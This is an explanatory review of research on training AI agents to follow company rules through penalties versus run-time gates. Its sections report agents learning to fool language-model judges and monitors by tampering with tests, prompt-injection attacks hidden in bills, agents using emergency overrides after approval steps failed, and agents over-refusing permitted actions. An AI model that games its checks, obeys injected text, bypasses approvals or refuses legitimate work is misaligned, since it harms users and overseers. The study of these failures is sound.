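|---|---|---|---|---|
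| Checks identity, changes address | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Checks identity, changes address | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Changes address at once | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Changes address at once | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

*RLVP* expresses this through the variance of the reward within a group. If *O* is the outcome and Φ the rule score with weight β, then

Var(*O* + βΦ) = Var(*O*) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(*O*, Φ)

When every attempt has the same outcome, the first and last terms are zero, and the agent can learn only from differences in Φ.

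Identical outcomes are common. In a set of simulated file-management tasks, 65% of updates under outcome-only training came from groups in which every attempt failed and scored the same, so they gave no learning signal. A common remedy called DAPO discards such groups and samples new ones, but 54% of updates still gave no signal, and it generated 5.6 times as many attempts. With credits and penalties for individual actions, the share of such updates fell to 8%.

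A penalty on the whole trajectory would also have separated the four address changes, but *RLVP*'s method identifies which action was at fault. When the researchers combined the same credits and penalties into one total per trajectory, the agent needed twice as many attempts to learn the file-management tasks.

The most realistic test used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent types real commands into a computer running in a sealed container. The checking program flagged destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory tree or dropping a database. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each method:

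| | Outcome only | Outcome and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per task attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |

The agent with the penalty committed less than a fifth as many violations while doing more, so inactivity does not explain the drop. Its success rate was slightly lower, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. This is weak evidence that the penalty does not reduce success, because both agents failed about nine tasks in ten. The agent with the penalty still averaged 0.66 violations per attempt, or about two destructive commands in every three tasks, so a company would still need a filter before giving it access to a live database.

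On simpler simulated tasks in system administration and customer service, the full method did much better. It avoided violations in nearly every attempt and its success rate stayed high, while outcome-only agents broke a rule nearly every time.

### The inaction trap

With a penalty of 1 and no task reward, the unapproved lamp refund would earn −1, while referring it to the manager and giving up would both earn 0, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the referral to giving up. If a referral ever led to a penalty, even by mistake, giving up would be the best strategy. *RLVP* calls this the inaction trap.

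In one experiment, researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs for a program to check. They penalized each faulty step and gave no rewards. In all three training runs, the success rate fell to essentially zero, because the model could avoid penalties by not attempting any steps.

Their main remedy is to keep rewarding the outcome, but an experiment with small neural networks shows that this may not be enough. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach places in a simulated café that had an unstated local rule, such as which door to use. Agents gained 10 points for reaching a goal and lost 20 for breaking the rule. Without penalties, two types of network completed the task 100% and 98.3% of the time in the familiar café. With penalties, these figures fell to 10.7% and 16.0%. The penalized agents spent about 55% of their steps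 waiting, and in a fifth of the tests they did nothing else.

The agents became less active but learned little about the rule. The share of tests in which they reached both goals without a violation rose only from 6.7% to 8.0% for one type and from 8.7% to 12.7% for the other. Extra reward for moving towards the goal restored some activity, with task success of 39.0% and 54.7%, but did not consistently improve compliance. The comparison is harsher than a company's situation because the agents had to guess the rule. The runs without compliance penalties also left out a 5-point penalty for collisions, and each result comes from one training run per rule.

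Penalties can also teach language models to stop answering questions they could get right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The training questions included many that the model usually got wrong. On a separate set of questions it could answer, its typical probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates, in all three runs. The model still had the knowledge, since it was right at least 94% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

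The penalties for hard questions also stopped the model from answering easy ones, because the same parameters control whether it answers either kind. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering for about 6,000 updates before it recovered, though the researchers ran this test only once.

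In their analysis, the collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average. A company can roughly check for this before training by estimating the base model's average score with the penalty included. In Shen's low-limit API tasks, the base model did 67.5% of the work and would have lost 1 point in 27.1% of attempts, for an average score of about 0.40. Working was clearly better than doing nothing, and Shen's agent kept working. If the average is negative, the retailer should expect the agent to avoid all refunds, even simple ones.

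Making the penalty smaller may not help once the agent has nearly stopped acting. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight breaks the rule and the other seven do nothing. GRPO standardises rewards within the group, so the violation has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. Che and colleagues suggest a design in which the model always answers during training and reports its confidence. The developer sets the threshold for declining only at deployment, which in effect moves the decision from the reward to a run-time check.

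### Testing the four design rules

*RLVP* offers four rules for avoiding the trap. Developers should penalize specific actions, not a lack of progress, and keep the outcome reward as the main incentive. They should also pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant step, and make sure that the agent sometimes takes that step in training and can't fake it.

The advice to penalize only actions follows from how the trap works. If an agent loses points for unproductive steps, it loses the fewest by taking no steps. But many company rules require the agent to act, like the retailer's rule that every refund be followed by a written confirmation. The retailer can still penalize an action here, such as closing the ticket before sending the confirmation. It also needs to make the task reward depend on closing tickets, or the agent will leave them open.

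The outcome reward looks necessary, but the café and question-answering experiments show that it isn't sufficient. The proof-writing experiment doesn't isolate the outcome reward's effect, because none of the five reward designs it compared combined the penalty with a plain outcome reward.

The evidence for the credit is mixed. In the proof experiment, adding a credit to the penalty prevented collapse in one of three runs. On the simulated office tasks, agents trained with neither the credit nor example conversations did not reliably learn to be both compliant and successful. Shen's agents, however, learned from a penalty alone. This may be partly because Shen's base model already complied in 73% of attempts on the API tasks, so there was plenty of good behaviour to reinforce. An agent may also pursue the credit for its own sake, as the merchant did when it stayed in the game to earn its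 compliance reward. *RLVP* found a mild version of this, in which agents took longer and more cautious routes than the task needed. It therefore phases out the credits and penalties once the agent complies.

The evidence most strongly supports making sure the agent sometimes takes the compliant step. In one *RLVP* task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The base model never read the access file, even with the rule in its instructions, so every method based on reward alone failed completely. With a single example of the correct procedure added, the agent succeeded on all of the test tasks. If the retailer's agent never writes to a manager in training, a few example conversations may improve compliance more than any change to the penalty.

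The test closest to real customer service gave the least encouraging results. On airline tasks in the style of τ-bench, generic rules such as "confirm before calling" led the agent to stop making risky calls. Rules taken from the airline's own policies didn't have this effect, but agents trained with them never did better on average than agents trained on the outcome alone. In one comparison, the outcome-only agent's training reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50, while that of an agent trained with coded airline rules rose from 0.10 to 0.35.

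This may be partly because the task score already covers many of the airline's rules. Yu found that 95–99% of successful attempts on a similar set of airline tasks contained no violation. But *RLVP* compares the airline agents by their reward, not by how many rules they broke, so the penalty may have improved compliance without raising the score.

### Small models, simulated work and known rules

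The agents in these two studies are small by late-2026 standards. Shen used a 4-billion-parameter model throughout, and *RLVP*'s models for office and terminal tasks had at most 8 billion. Shen expects stronger models to start out safer but leaves open whether task-only training would corrupt them more or less than it does smaller ones.

Current models would start training with very different violation rates. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) measured how often 12 models broke rules during realistic work. The average violation rate was 4.7% when the user stated the rule and 32.2% when the rule was in a document. For rules in documents, six models had rates between 50% and 66%, and the other six had rates between 0.5% and 6.2%. At 0.5%, only about 4% of groups of eight attempts would contain a violation, so a penalty would provide little training signal at first. However, a low starting rate doesn't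 guarantee that training is harmless, as Shen's nine initially clean tasks show.

The work itself was mostly simulated, as it was in the training experiment by Elkoussy and Perez. In that experiment, compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points and correct answers by 38 on types of procedure that the agent had not seen in training. This supports the view that agents can learn procedures from a reward, but the tools were arithmetic functions with names like "tool_a", and the study included no refund requests or disputes.

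The researchers also knew every rule in advance and could write a check for each, which a company usually can't do. If the retailer forgets to code a rule against splitting refunds, the penalty won't directly discourage splitting them, and the task reward may encourage it. The agent might then behave like Shen's task-trained agent, whose violations nearly tripled even though the rule was in its instructions. The penalty may still give some protection against violations of the missing rule, but the transfer results suggest that this would be patchy.

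Finally, in the main experiments the checks caught every violation of the rules they covered. A company can't expect that from a language-model judge.

### How an agent learns to get past a judge

*RLVP* compared a coded rule with a judge, which was the same model as the agent, on customer-service tasks. The judge caught every violation that the rule caught, and 94% of the violations it flagged were real. But when the judge provided the training signal, violations stayed at about 0.94 per attempt and no task succeeded, while training with the coded rule reduced violations to 0.38 per attempt. The paper attributes the failure to the judge's false alarms, because a copy of the judge that was kept fixed during training failed in the same way.

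The contrast is less decisive than it looks. With the coded rule, the average success rate over three runs was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would produce. The experiment also shows that training with the judge failed to teach the agent, not that the agent learned to fool the judge.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, observed agents learning to evade their monitors. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could get full marks by tampering with the tests, and penalized it whenever a monitor detected tampering. One monitor was a much larger language model, and another was a small classifier that read the agent's internal activity. With either monitor, most training runs still ended in cheating.

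The researchers then simulated monitors that made their mistakes at random. Even at 70% or 90% accuracy, these did at least as well as the real monitors. When a 90% accurate monitor errs at random, cheating scores less on average than an honest attempt, about 0.8 points compared with about 1.25. A real monitor's errors are consistent, so training reinforces any style of answer that the monitor wrongly accepts, even if the agent doesn't understand the monitor.

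Which weakness will an agent find first? Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict it by multiplying how often the agent already produces a certain kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. Here is how this might look for the retailer, with invented figures and 256 attempts per update:

| Bad answer | Agent writes it | Judge accepts it | Wrongly rewarded per update |
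|---|---|---|---|
| Vague promise of a refund | 3% | 30% | 2.3 |
| False claim that a manager approved | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |

The false claim fools the judge more often, but the vague promise earns rewards faster and should spread first. In the main experiments by Lyu and colleagues, agents exploited a judge in 12 training runs. This calculation identified the first weakness they exploited in all 12, while the judge's error rate alone identified it in six. The calculation also explains why agents may exploit a more accurate judge more often. One judge was right 97.9% of the time and another 93.3%, but on hard problems agents exploited the more accurate one in all three runs and the other in one, because the more accurate judge happened to accept the bad answers these agents produced.

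Agents exploited the judges only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. GRPO then reinforces that answer more strongly than it would on an easy problem, where several answers earn a reward. The experiments used a small model on mathematics problems, and the researchers had to plant the bad answers in it beforehand. Otherwise, the model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and the control runs showed no exploitation. A company can run the same calculation before training by sampling its agent's answers and testing the judge on the bad ones.

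Better monitoring helps. Wong and colleagues used a more capable judge, made it flag answers more readily and added easier training tasks. These changes removed nearly all of the misbehaviour that training had caused in two other settings, where the model had learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses or to invent facts. Flagging more answers or increasing the penalty suppresses cheating more effectively, but it also gives the agent a stronger incentive to find answers that the monitor misses.

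A judge's accuracy on a fixed test before training poorly predicted how accurate it would remain once agents trained against it. Four judges did about equally well on such a test, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Judges that had played no part in training were also less accurate on the trained agents' answers. In three runs where the original judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, the accuracy of three such judges fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A retailer that checks its trained agent with a second language model could therefore miss many of the same violations, so it should also have people read some of the conversations.

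## What happens when the same rules are used for training and for filtering?

A retailer that has coded a gate to allow or block an agent's refund calls can also use it to grade the agent's attempts in training. The company then has only one set of rules to maintain, and it trains the agent on the same refund limit that the gate enforces. But a mistake in the rules then affects both the agent and the gate.

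The most detailed test of this idea is Policy-Verified Self-Training, which Yu published in October 2026.

### From a blocked call to a training example

Yu used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles banking, travel and office tasks while an attacker hides instructions in the material it reads. This is called prompt injection. For example, a bill the user wants paid might contain a line telling the agent to send money to someone else.

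AgentDojo has no company rules, so Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each kind of task. A compiler from earlier work turned each page into code. A language model extracted candidate rules from the text five times, a majority vote kept the stable ones, and automatic checks repaired or rejected the faulty ones. One banking rule forbids payments to recipients that the user never named and that don't appear in the account's history. The gate keeps what the user wrote separate from what the tools returned, so text in a malicious bill never counts as the user's request.

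Training had four steps:

1. The agent, a model with 8 billion parameters called Qwen3-8B, attempted each training task four times, both with and without an attack. This produced 2,351 trajectories.
2. The gate replayed each trajectory and marked every call it would have refused.
3. Yu fine-tuned the agent on 158 trajectories that completed the task without a forbidden call.
4. Yu then built 113 pairs of attempts at the same task. The preferred attempt succeeded and complied. The rejected one contained a forbidden call, and Yu cut it off right after that call.

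For the lamp customer, the preferred attempt might be one where the agent gets the manager's approval before paying, while the rejected one would end with the unapproved $350 payment.

The agent learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which needs no reward number. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × (*a* − *b*))

Here *a* is how much the log-probability of the preferred attempt has risen since this stage began, and *b* is the same for the rejected attempt. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. At the start, *a* and *b* are both zero and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred attempt becomes ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. Since the loss depends only on the difference *a* − *b*, training can reduce it just by making the rejected attempt less likely. Yu added a smaller term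 that trains the agent to reproduce the preferred attempt.

The study does state a reward with a compliance penalty:

reward = task success (0 or 1) − λ × number of forbidden calls

But Yu never optimised it. The pairs depend only on whether a trajectory contains a forbidden call, so λ had no effect and Yu didn't choose a value for it. The experiment therefore shows what an agent can learn from a gate's verdicts, but doesn't test a penalty like Shen's. Some agents try out new ways past a judge when they train against it, but Yu's agent couldn't do this with the gate because Yu collected all the attempts before training.

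### What the agent learned from the verdicts

Yu tested the agents on tasks held out from training, with an attack in every attempt and the gate switched off. To see whether the verdicts themselves mattered, Yu also trained three control agents whose rejected attempts were chosen differently. Most figures below are averages over three training runs, but the agent trained on successful attacks had only one run.

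| Rejected attempts used in training | Share of them with a violation | Trajectories with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | – | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| None (compliant successes only) | – | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Chosen by the gate | 100% | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| Failures without a violation | 0% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
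| Successful attacks | 54% | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |

Imitating compliant successes helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from the rejected attempts, and the trained agent committed fewer violations when more of those attempts contained one. Preference training itself can't explain this, because the control with violation-free failures did no better than imitation alone. That control had only 73 pairs, but violations still fell to 6.2% in a single run when Yu cut the gate's set to the same size.

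The agent trained on successful attacks resisted attacks just as well but broke the rules about twice as often. An attack label marks only successful attacks, while the gate also marks forbidden calls that don't achieve the attacker's goal.

The trained agent completed 39.9% of tasks, up from 35.5% before training, but the untrained agent is an easy baseline to beat. The control that learned from arbitrary failures completed 45.1%, so choosing the rejected attempts by compliance may have lowered the completion rate by about five points.

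Some of the learning carried over to new conditions. With a differently worded attack, the violation rate fell from 37.7% to 11.0%. When Yu left the office tasks out of training, the violation rate on those tasks still fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, compared with 14.1% for an agent that had trained on them. Most of this drop came from the tools for sending email and creating calendar events, which the office and travel tasks share. But forbidden file deletions, which only the office rules cover, rose from 3.9% to 8.3% of trajectories.

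### With the gate switched back on

The next table compares the same kinds of agent with the gate off and on, using one training run for each.

| Agent | Tasks completed, gate off | Tasks completed, gate on | Trajectories where the gate intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.5% | 32.2% | 39.2% |
| Compliant successes only | 41.0% | 37.8% | 29.1% |
| Rejections chosen by the gate | 40.0% | 36.0% | 8.8% |
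| Violation-free rejections | 40.1% | 39.5% | 31.8% |

Training on the verdicts reduced interventions by 78%. These rates apply to an agent under constant attack, so the gate would intervene less often in ordinary work. A second model, with 4 billion parameters, had a similar drop in its intervention rate, from 36.1% to 10.6%, but its task completion rate with the gate off fell from 48.6% to 38.0% after training.

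With the gate on, the agent that had learned to comply completed no more tasks than the controls that hadn't. The differences between the trained agents are too small to rank them on a single run each, but they are no evidence that learned compliance makes an agent more productive behind a gate. The gate still checks every call, so the company saves no checking time. It does save the work of handling refused calls, which is large if each one goes to a manager and small if the agent tries something else.

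### Learning to avoid the tool

Yu's agent also stopped making some permitted calls because other calls to the same tool had been rejected in training.

The travel tasks show the clearest loss. Two of the held-out tasks required the agent to change the records, in both cases by adding a calendar event. Each task was attempted under seven attacks, and the untrained agent completed 64.3% of these attempts. The agent trained on the gate's verdicts completed none, because it had stopped creating calendar events. Its success rate over all the travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%.

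In the banking tasks, forbidden payments fell from 91.1 per 100 trajectories to zero, but permitted payments also fell, from 24.4 to 2.2. Part of the drop in permitted payments was probably desirable, because the gate permits payments to anyone in the account's history, including some that an attacker requested. The share of banking tasks completed stayed at 40%.

A more direct test used 41 situations, each in two versions, with the same call having a permitted target in one and a forbidden target in the other. After training, the agent's rate of forbidden calls fell from 56.1% to zero, while its rate of permitted calls rose from 19.5% to 24.4%, so it had learned more than to stop acting. But all ten of its permitted calls were payments or emails, and it never made a hotel booking or a calendar entry, permitted or not. The test was also somewhat easy, because 13 of the 41 situations had appeared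 in the agent's rejected training attempts.

Yu argues that an agent can learn the boundary between permitted and forbidden uses only if it sees both. The compliant training attempts contained no permitted payments. The retailer's training data should therefore include plenty of large refunds that a manager approved. Such examples may not be enough, because the travel data contained 25 legitimate calendar events and the agent still stopped using the calendar tool. When Yu limited how often each tool appeared in rejected attempts, the overall completion rate rose to 43.9%, but the travel tasks didn't recover.

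The worst case came from the airline tasks of τ²-bench. After preference training, the agent made no changes to any booking in 60 conversations. It still succeeded in 31.7% of them, compared with 21.7% for the untrained model, because the correct response in many airline tasks is to refuse. The model that preference training started from had succeeded in 40.0%, though its earlier training had included some of the test tasks.

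A company that tracked only violations and success would have seen an agent that broke no rules and outperformed the original model. Yu found the problem by counting the changes the agent made. The problem probably arose because most of the rejected airline attempts ended in the kinds of changes the tasks required.

### When the gate is wrong

The gate also blocked some legitimate actions. One travel rule requires that the user has asked for a change, which it checks by looking for twelve words such as "schedule" and "update". A user who wrote "add an event" used none of them, so the gate blocked the event. With the gate on, the untrained agent's success on the two travel tasks that required a change fell from 64.3% to 21.4%. Another rule blocked a payment to an account number printed in a bill, even though the user had asked the agent to pay that bill.

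Training on such verdicts makes the error worse. Of 570 successful training trajectories, 71 contained a call that the gate would refuse, and in 26 of these the refused call was the action the user had requested. Yu's method left these 26 out of the examples of good behaviour, so the agent never learned from them.

Yu recommends checking the gate before training by running the untrained agent with the gate off, replaying its successful attempts through the gate, and looking for refusals of actions that the task required. Each refusal includes the name of the responsible rule, so an engineer knows what to fix. Yu found these errors this way but trained with the rules unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show how much a corrected gate would have helped.

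This check can only find rules that are too strict, not ones that are too lax. The calendar rule tests whether the user asked for some change, not whether they asked for this event, and one attacker's calendar event got through for that reason while the gate was on. The same gate produced the training labels, the run-time verdicts and the reported violation rate, so a violation that the gate misses counts as compliance in all three. AgentDojo has its own test of whether an attack succeeded, so the fall in successful attacks from 12.4% to 0.5% is better evidence of real improvement than the fall in violations.

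### One specification, tested on different models

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez use one set of rules to grade finished runs, block calls and set rewards during training. They tested blocking on seven models they hadn't trained, with 360 runs per model in each setting. "Block and warn" lets an agent override a block by repeating the call, while "soft block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

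| Model | No blocking | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block and warn raised the compliance score of five models and slightly lowered it for two that already scored well. Soft block lowered the score of three models. A filter can lower the score because the score also counts required steps, and an agent whose run ends early never takes them. Agents rarely used the override, so most of the gain from block and warn came from agents that changed course after the warning.

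The training experiment used an eighth model, Qwen3-4B. Training raised its compliance score on the full benchmark from 0.562 to 0.775 and its share of correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%. Its tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1 per task. The untrained model had cycled through its tools without making progress and repeatedly broken the rules about order, so part of the gain came from no longer doing this. On procedures unlike any in training, compliance rose less, from 0.606 to 0.724.

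These results can't show whether training or blocking works better. Elkoussy and Perez didn't train any of the seven larger models, and they report no run of the trained small model with blocking. The trained small model scored 0.775, compared with 0.717 for Gemma-4-26B with block and warn, but it had practised simplified versions of many of the same procedures. The compliance score also made up only half of its training reward, so the improvement may not have come from that score alone.

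### All four combinations in one game

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld tested training and filtering on the same agent, separately and together. The agent played a small version of Pac-Man on a grid of 15 squares, with one ghost. Eating a special pellet made the ghost edible. The rules forbade eating the ghost, even though doing so earned 200 extra points.

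A theorem prover applied the rules in each situation. In training, the agent received a penalty for making a forbidden move, and at run time a filter removed forbidden moves from its options. The dissertation *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) added agents that earned only the game's reward but trained with the filter on. Each result below comes from 1,000 test games.

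| Training | Games won, filter off | Ghosts eaten per game, filter off | Games won, filter on | Ghosts eaten per game, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 68.5% | 0.851 | 46.6% | 0 |
| Game reward, inside the filter | 54.8% | 0.478 | 80.5% | 0.138 |
| Game reward and penalty | 82.0% | 0.142 | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The penalty alone prevented most violations, but the agent still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. The filter alone prevented all violations, but the agent won many fewer games because it had learned a strategy for a game in which it could eat ghosts. Neufeld compares this to a car that plans a route along a private road and has to turn back at the entrance. A car that knew the rule beforehand would have taken another road. With both, the agent won most often and ate one ghost in 1,000 games.

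The advantage of combining the two was much smaller in a larger maze with two ghosts. There, the agent won 90.7% of games with the filter alone, 91.9% with the penalty alone and 90.4% with both. It ate 0.043, 0.034 and 0.021 ghosts per game, respectively. With the filter on, most of the remaining violations happened when ghosts trapped the agent and every available move broke the rule. A filter that looks one move ahead can't prevent this, but a penalty encourages the agent to avoid such positions.

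In the larger game, the agent trained with the penalty also avoided ghosts it was allowed to eat. When Neufeld changed the rules to permit eating blue ghosts but not orange ones, the agent went on avoiding both. It couldn't learn the exception because its description of the game didn't include a ghost's colour. Once Neufeld added the colour, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones. Another version, which ranked the rule strictly above the game score, never moved from its starting position.

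### Can a penalty and a filter disagree about the same rule?

Even with identical rules, a penalty and a filter can favour different actions. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) again uses the merchant game, where the merchant must avoid dangerous areas. On one map, the merchant could either enter a dangerous area now or avoid it and pass through two others later. An agent trained to minimise its total number of violations entered the first area. A filter that judges each move separately would have blocked that move, causing two violations instead of one.

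Whether the agent's choice is acceptable depends on the rule. A company might well accept one late confirmation email to prevent two others, but few finance departments would want an agent to make one unapproved payment to prevent two others.

The same study presents a faster way to share rules between training and filtering. Before training, a program computes the verdict for every combination of relevant facts and actions and stores it in a table. Building the table took about half a second, and training for 1,000 games then took 7 milliseconds instead of 1.5 seconds. The number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact, so a full table is practical only for small sets of rules.

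### Should the agent train with the filter on?

In the small Pac-Man game, agents trained with the filter on did well only if it stayed on afterwards. They had never tried a forbidden move, so their estimate of its value stayed at the initial zero. Without the filter, a forbidden move therefore ranked highest whenever every permitted move had a negative estimate. Agents trained with an action mask had a similar problem when the mask was removed.

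Training inside the filter also taught the agent to exploit a gap in the rules. If the agent and the ghost entered the special pellet's square at the same moment, the game made the ghost edible and then let the agent eat it. The filter had already approved the move because the ghost wasn't edible when the agent chose the move. The agent ate 0.138 ghosts per game this way with the filter on, and the system recorded no violations. When Neufeld added a rule against entering that square, the agent ate no ghosts and won 81.2% of games.

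The strongest case for training with the filter on comes from research on robots. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not limit how well a single agent can eventually perform. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the result to two competing agents, as long as both stick to safe actions. Their proof relies on the filter leaving every safe action unchanged, so that an agent can still use the best safe strategy.

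Wu and colleagues tested the approach on four-legged robots in a simulated game. Each robot tried to reach the far end of the field and lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. They trained the filter, then trained the robots with it on. These robots won more often than those trained with eight other safety methods, which included penalties and constraints.

A company's gate rarely meets the condition in the proof. The gate that blocked "add an event" removed a good action, and no amount of training with that gate in place could have restored it.

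Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, combined a filter with a penalty. When their filter corrected a drone's command during training, the drone lost reward in proportion to the square of the correction:

reward = task reward − α × (size of correction)²

A drone trained without the filter followed its path badly once the filter was on, because it kept issuing commands that the filter changed. A drone trained with the filter and the penalty flew more smoothly and accurately. The retailer could similarly deduct a fixed amount from the agent's reward each time the gate blocks a refund, so that the agent learns to write to the manager first.

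### An enterprise simulation that compares something else

Of the studies here, *Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI* (Pasupuleti, Allala and colleagues, 2026) has the setting closest to ordinary business work. In its first scenario, four agents act as requester, manager, compliance officer and chief financial officer, and approve payments together. The rules include limits on amounts and separation of duties. The results come from 500 simulated episodes.

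| Method | Joint decisions that broke a rule | Utility, compared with no rules | Episodes without a valid decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 23.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Static rules | 0% | 71.3% | 12.8% |
| Lagrangian agents | 4.6% | 93.4% | 3.2% |
| CAMCO (combined method) | 0% | 96.8% | 1.2% |

CAMCO doesn't train the agents, so its results can't show that combining training with filtering works better than using either alone. They appear to show this in all three scenarios, including those on payroll and cloud software, where filtering prevents violations but lowers productivity, training keeps productivity high but allows some violations, and the combination does well on both. But CAMCO works entirely at run time. Each agent proposes an action, and the system replaces it with the nearest permitted one. If the total risk is still too high, the system raises a penalty on risk and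 asks for new proposals. It updates the penalty multiplier much as constrained training does, but the change affects only a single decision, and the agents learn nothing that lasts.

CAMCO and the static rules are therefore both filters, but the static rules only reject a bad proposal, while CAMCO also looks for an alternative. The gain from 71.3% to 96.8% is a good argument for filters that suggest a permitted alternative, as MENTOR does for business trips.

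The Lagrangian agents had a different disadvantage, because each applied its own multiplier and nothing checked their joint decision. Pasupuleti and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to this missing check. Separation of duties, for example, requires a joint check because two actions can each be acceptable alone but break the rule together. The study gives few details of how these agents learned, so the 4.6% is weak evidence of what a well-trained agent could achieve. The utility figures also include gains from decisions that broke the rules, which is why the unconstrained agents score 100%.

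### Replacement, combination and a fair test

None of these experiments supports removing the gate for a rule that must never be broken. Yu tested one run with the gate both on and off, and with it off the trained agent still made a forbidden call in 9.2% of attacked trajectories. The dissertation likewise concludes that penalty training and filtering are "best utilized in tandem".

It is less clear how much a company gains by adding training to a gate. In the small Pac-Man game, the penalty raised the share of games won behind the filter from 46.6% to 86.3%. In AgentDojo, the agent that learned from the gate's verdicts completed no more tasks behind the gate than the controls did. The difference may come from what the filter blocks. A forbidden call in AgentDojo usually serves the attacker, so the agent can carry on with the user's task after a block. In Pac-Man, the forbidden move was part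 of the agent's plan. The unapproved refund is more like the Pac-Man move, because the customer wants it and the agent earns task reward by paying it. Training may therefore help the retailer more than it helped Yu's AgentDojo agent.

A fair test would try all eight combinations of three choices: whether the reward includes a penalty, whether the filter is on during training, and whether it is on afterwards. Neufeld's small game covers six of them. The missing two are those in which the agent trains with both the penalty and the filter. Yu's experiment compares results with the filter on and off after training, but in its main comparison, all the training attempts came from an agent working without the filter.

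Everything else should stay the same across versions, including the starting model, the coded rules, the number of training attempts and the access to facts such as approvals. The filter should always respond to a forbidden call in the same way, since the choice between a warning and a forced stop changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's compliance score from 0.867 to 0.530. Each version needs several training runs, because many differences in these studies are only a few percentage points.

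The test should include many tasks in which the guarded action is permitted and necessary, so that an agent that never issues a refund scores badly. A check written independently of the shared rules should count the violations. Otherwise, an agent that found a gap in the rules like the one in Pac-Man would get a perfect compliance score.

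## How can a company test whether the agent will comply?

The right test depends on what enforces the rule. The retailer's refund gate is a short program, so an engineer can read it and work out what it will do with any call. If the agent has instead learned the refund limit, the retailer has to run it many times and count the violations, because nobody can read the limit from a neural network's parameters.

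### Testing a filter

Engineers test the gate's rules with cases on either side of each boundary. Without an approval, the gate should allow a $200 refund and block one of $200.01. It should also block a second $175 refund on the same order, and a $350 refund whose approval belongs to another order. Each case has one right answer, and if the gate is deterministic, engineers need to run each case only once.

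All of these cases call the same tool, so a gate based on the tool's name would fail. *CIVeX* (2026) also keeps the action name constant in its tests, which cover six kinds of technical operation, such as restarting a service. Within each kind, the context determines whether the action helps or harms.

The gate can also apply the right rule to the wrong facts, so its tests should include an outdated approvals table, an order in another currency and a database outage.

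The hardest part is covering every route to the action, including emergency options. A perfect gate on the refund tool achieves little if the agent can issue store credit or write directly to the payments database. In *Unfinished-Bench*, many work tools block the normal procedure when an approval is missing but also offer an emergency override. A judge model classified 178 violations. In the most common type, with 52 cases, the agent used such an override after the normal procedure had failed.

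These tests show that the gate does what its engineers intended, which may differ from what the finance department meant. They work only for coded gates. A filter that relies on a language model, like PolicyGuard, can make unpredictable mistakes, so the company has to sample its behaviour too.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent breaks the refund rule in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent conversations contain no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

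(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, the test would have caught at least one violation more than 95% of the time.

| Runs without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations this allows in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
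| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The first row applies to Shen's repair tasks, where the agent trained with a penalty broke no rules in 48 attempts. The true rate at which it breaks rules may well be zero, but 48 attempts are too few to rule out a rate of 5%.

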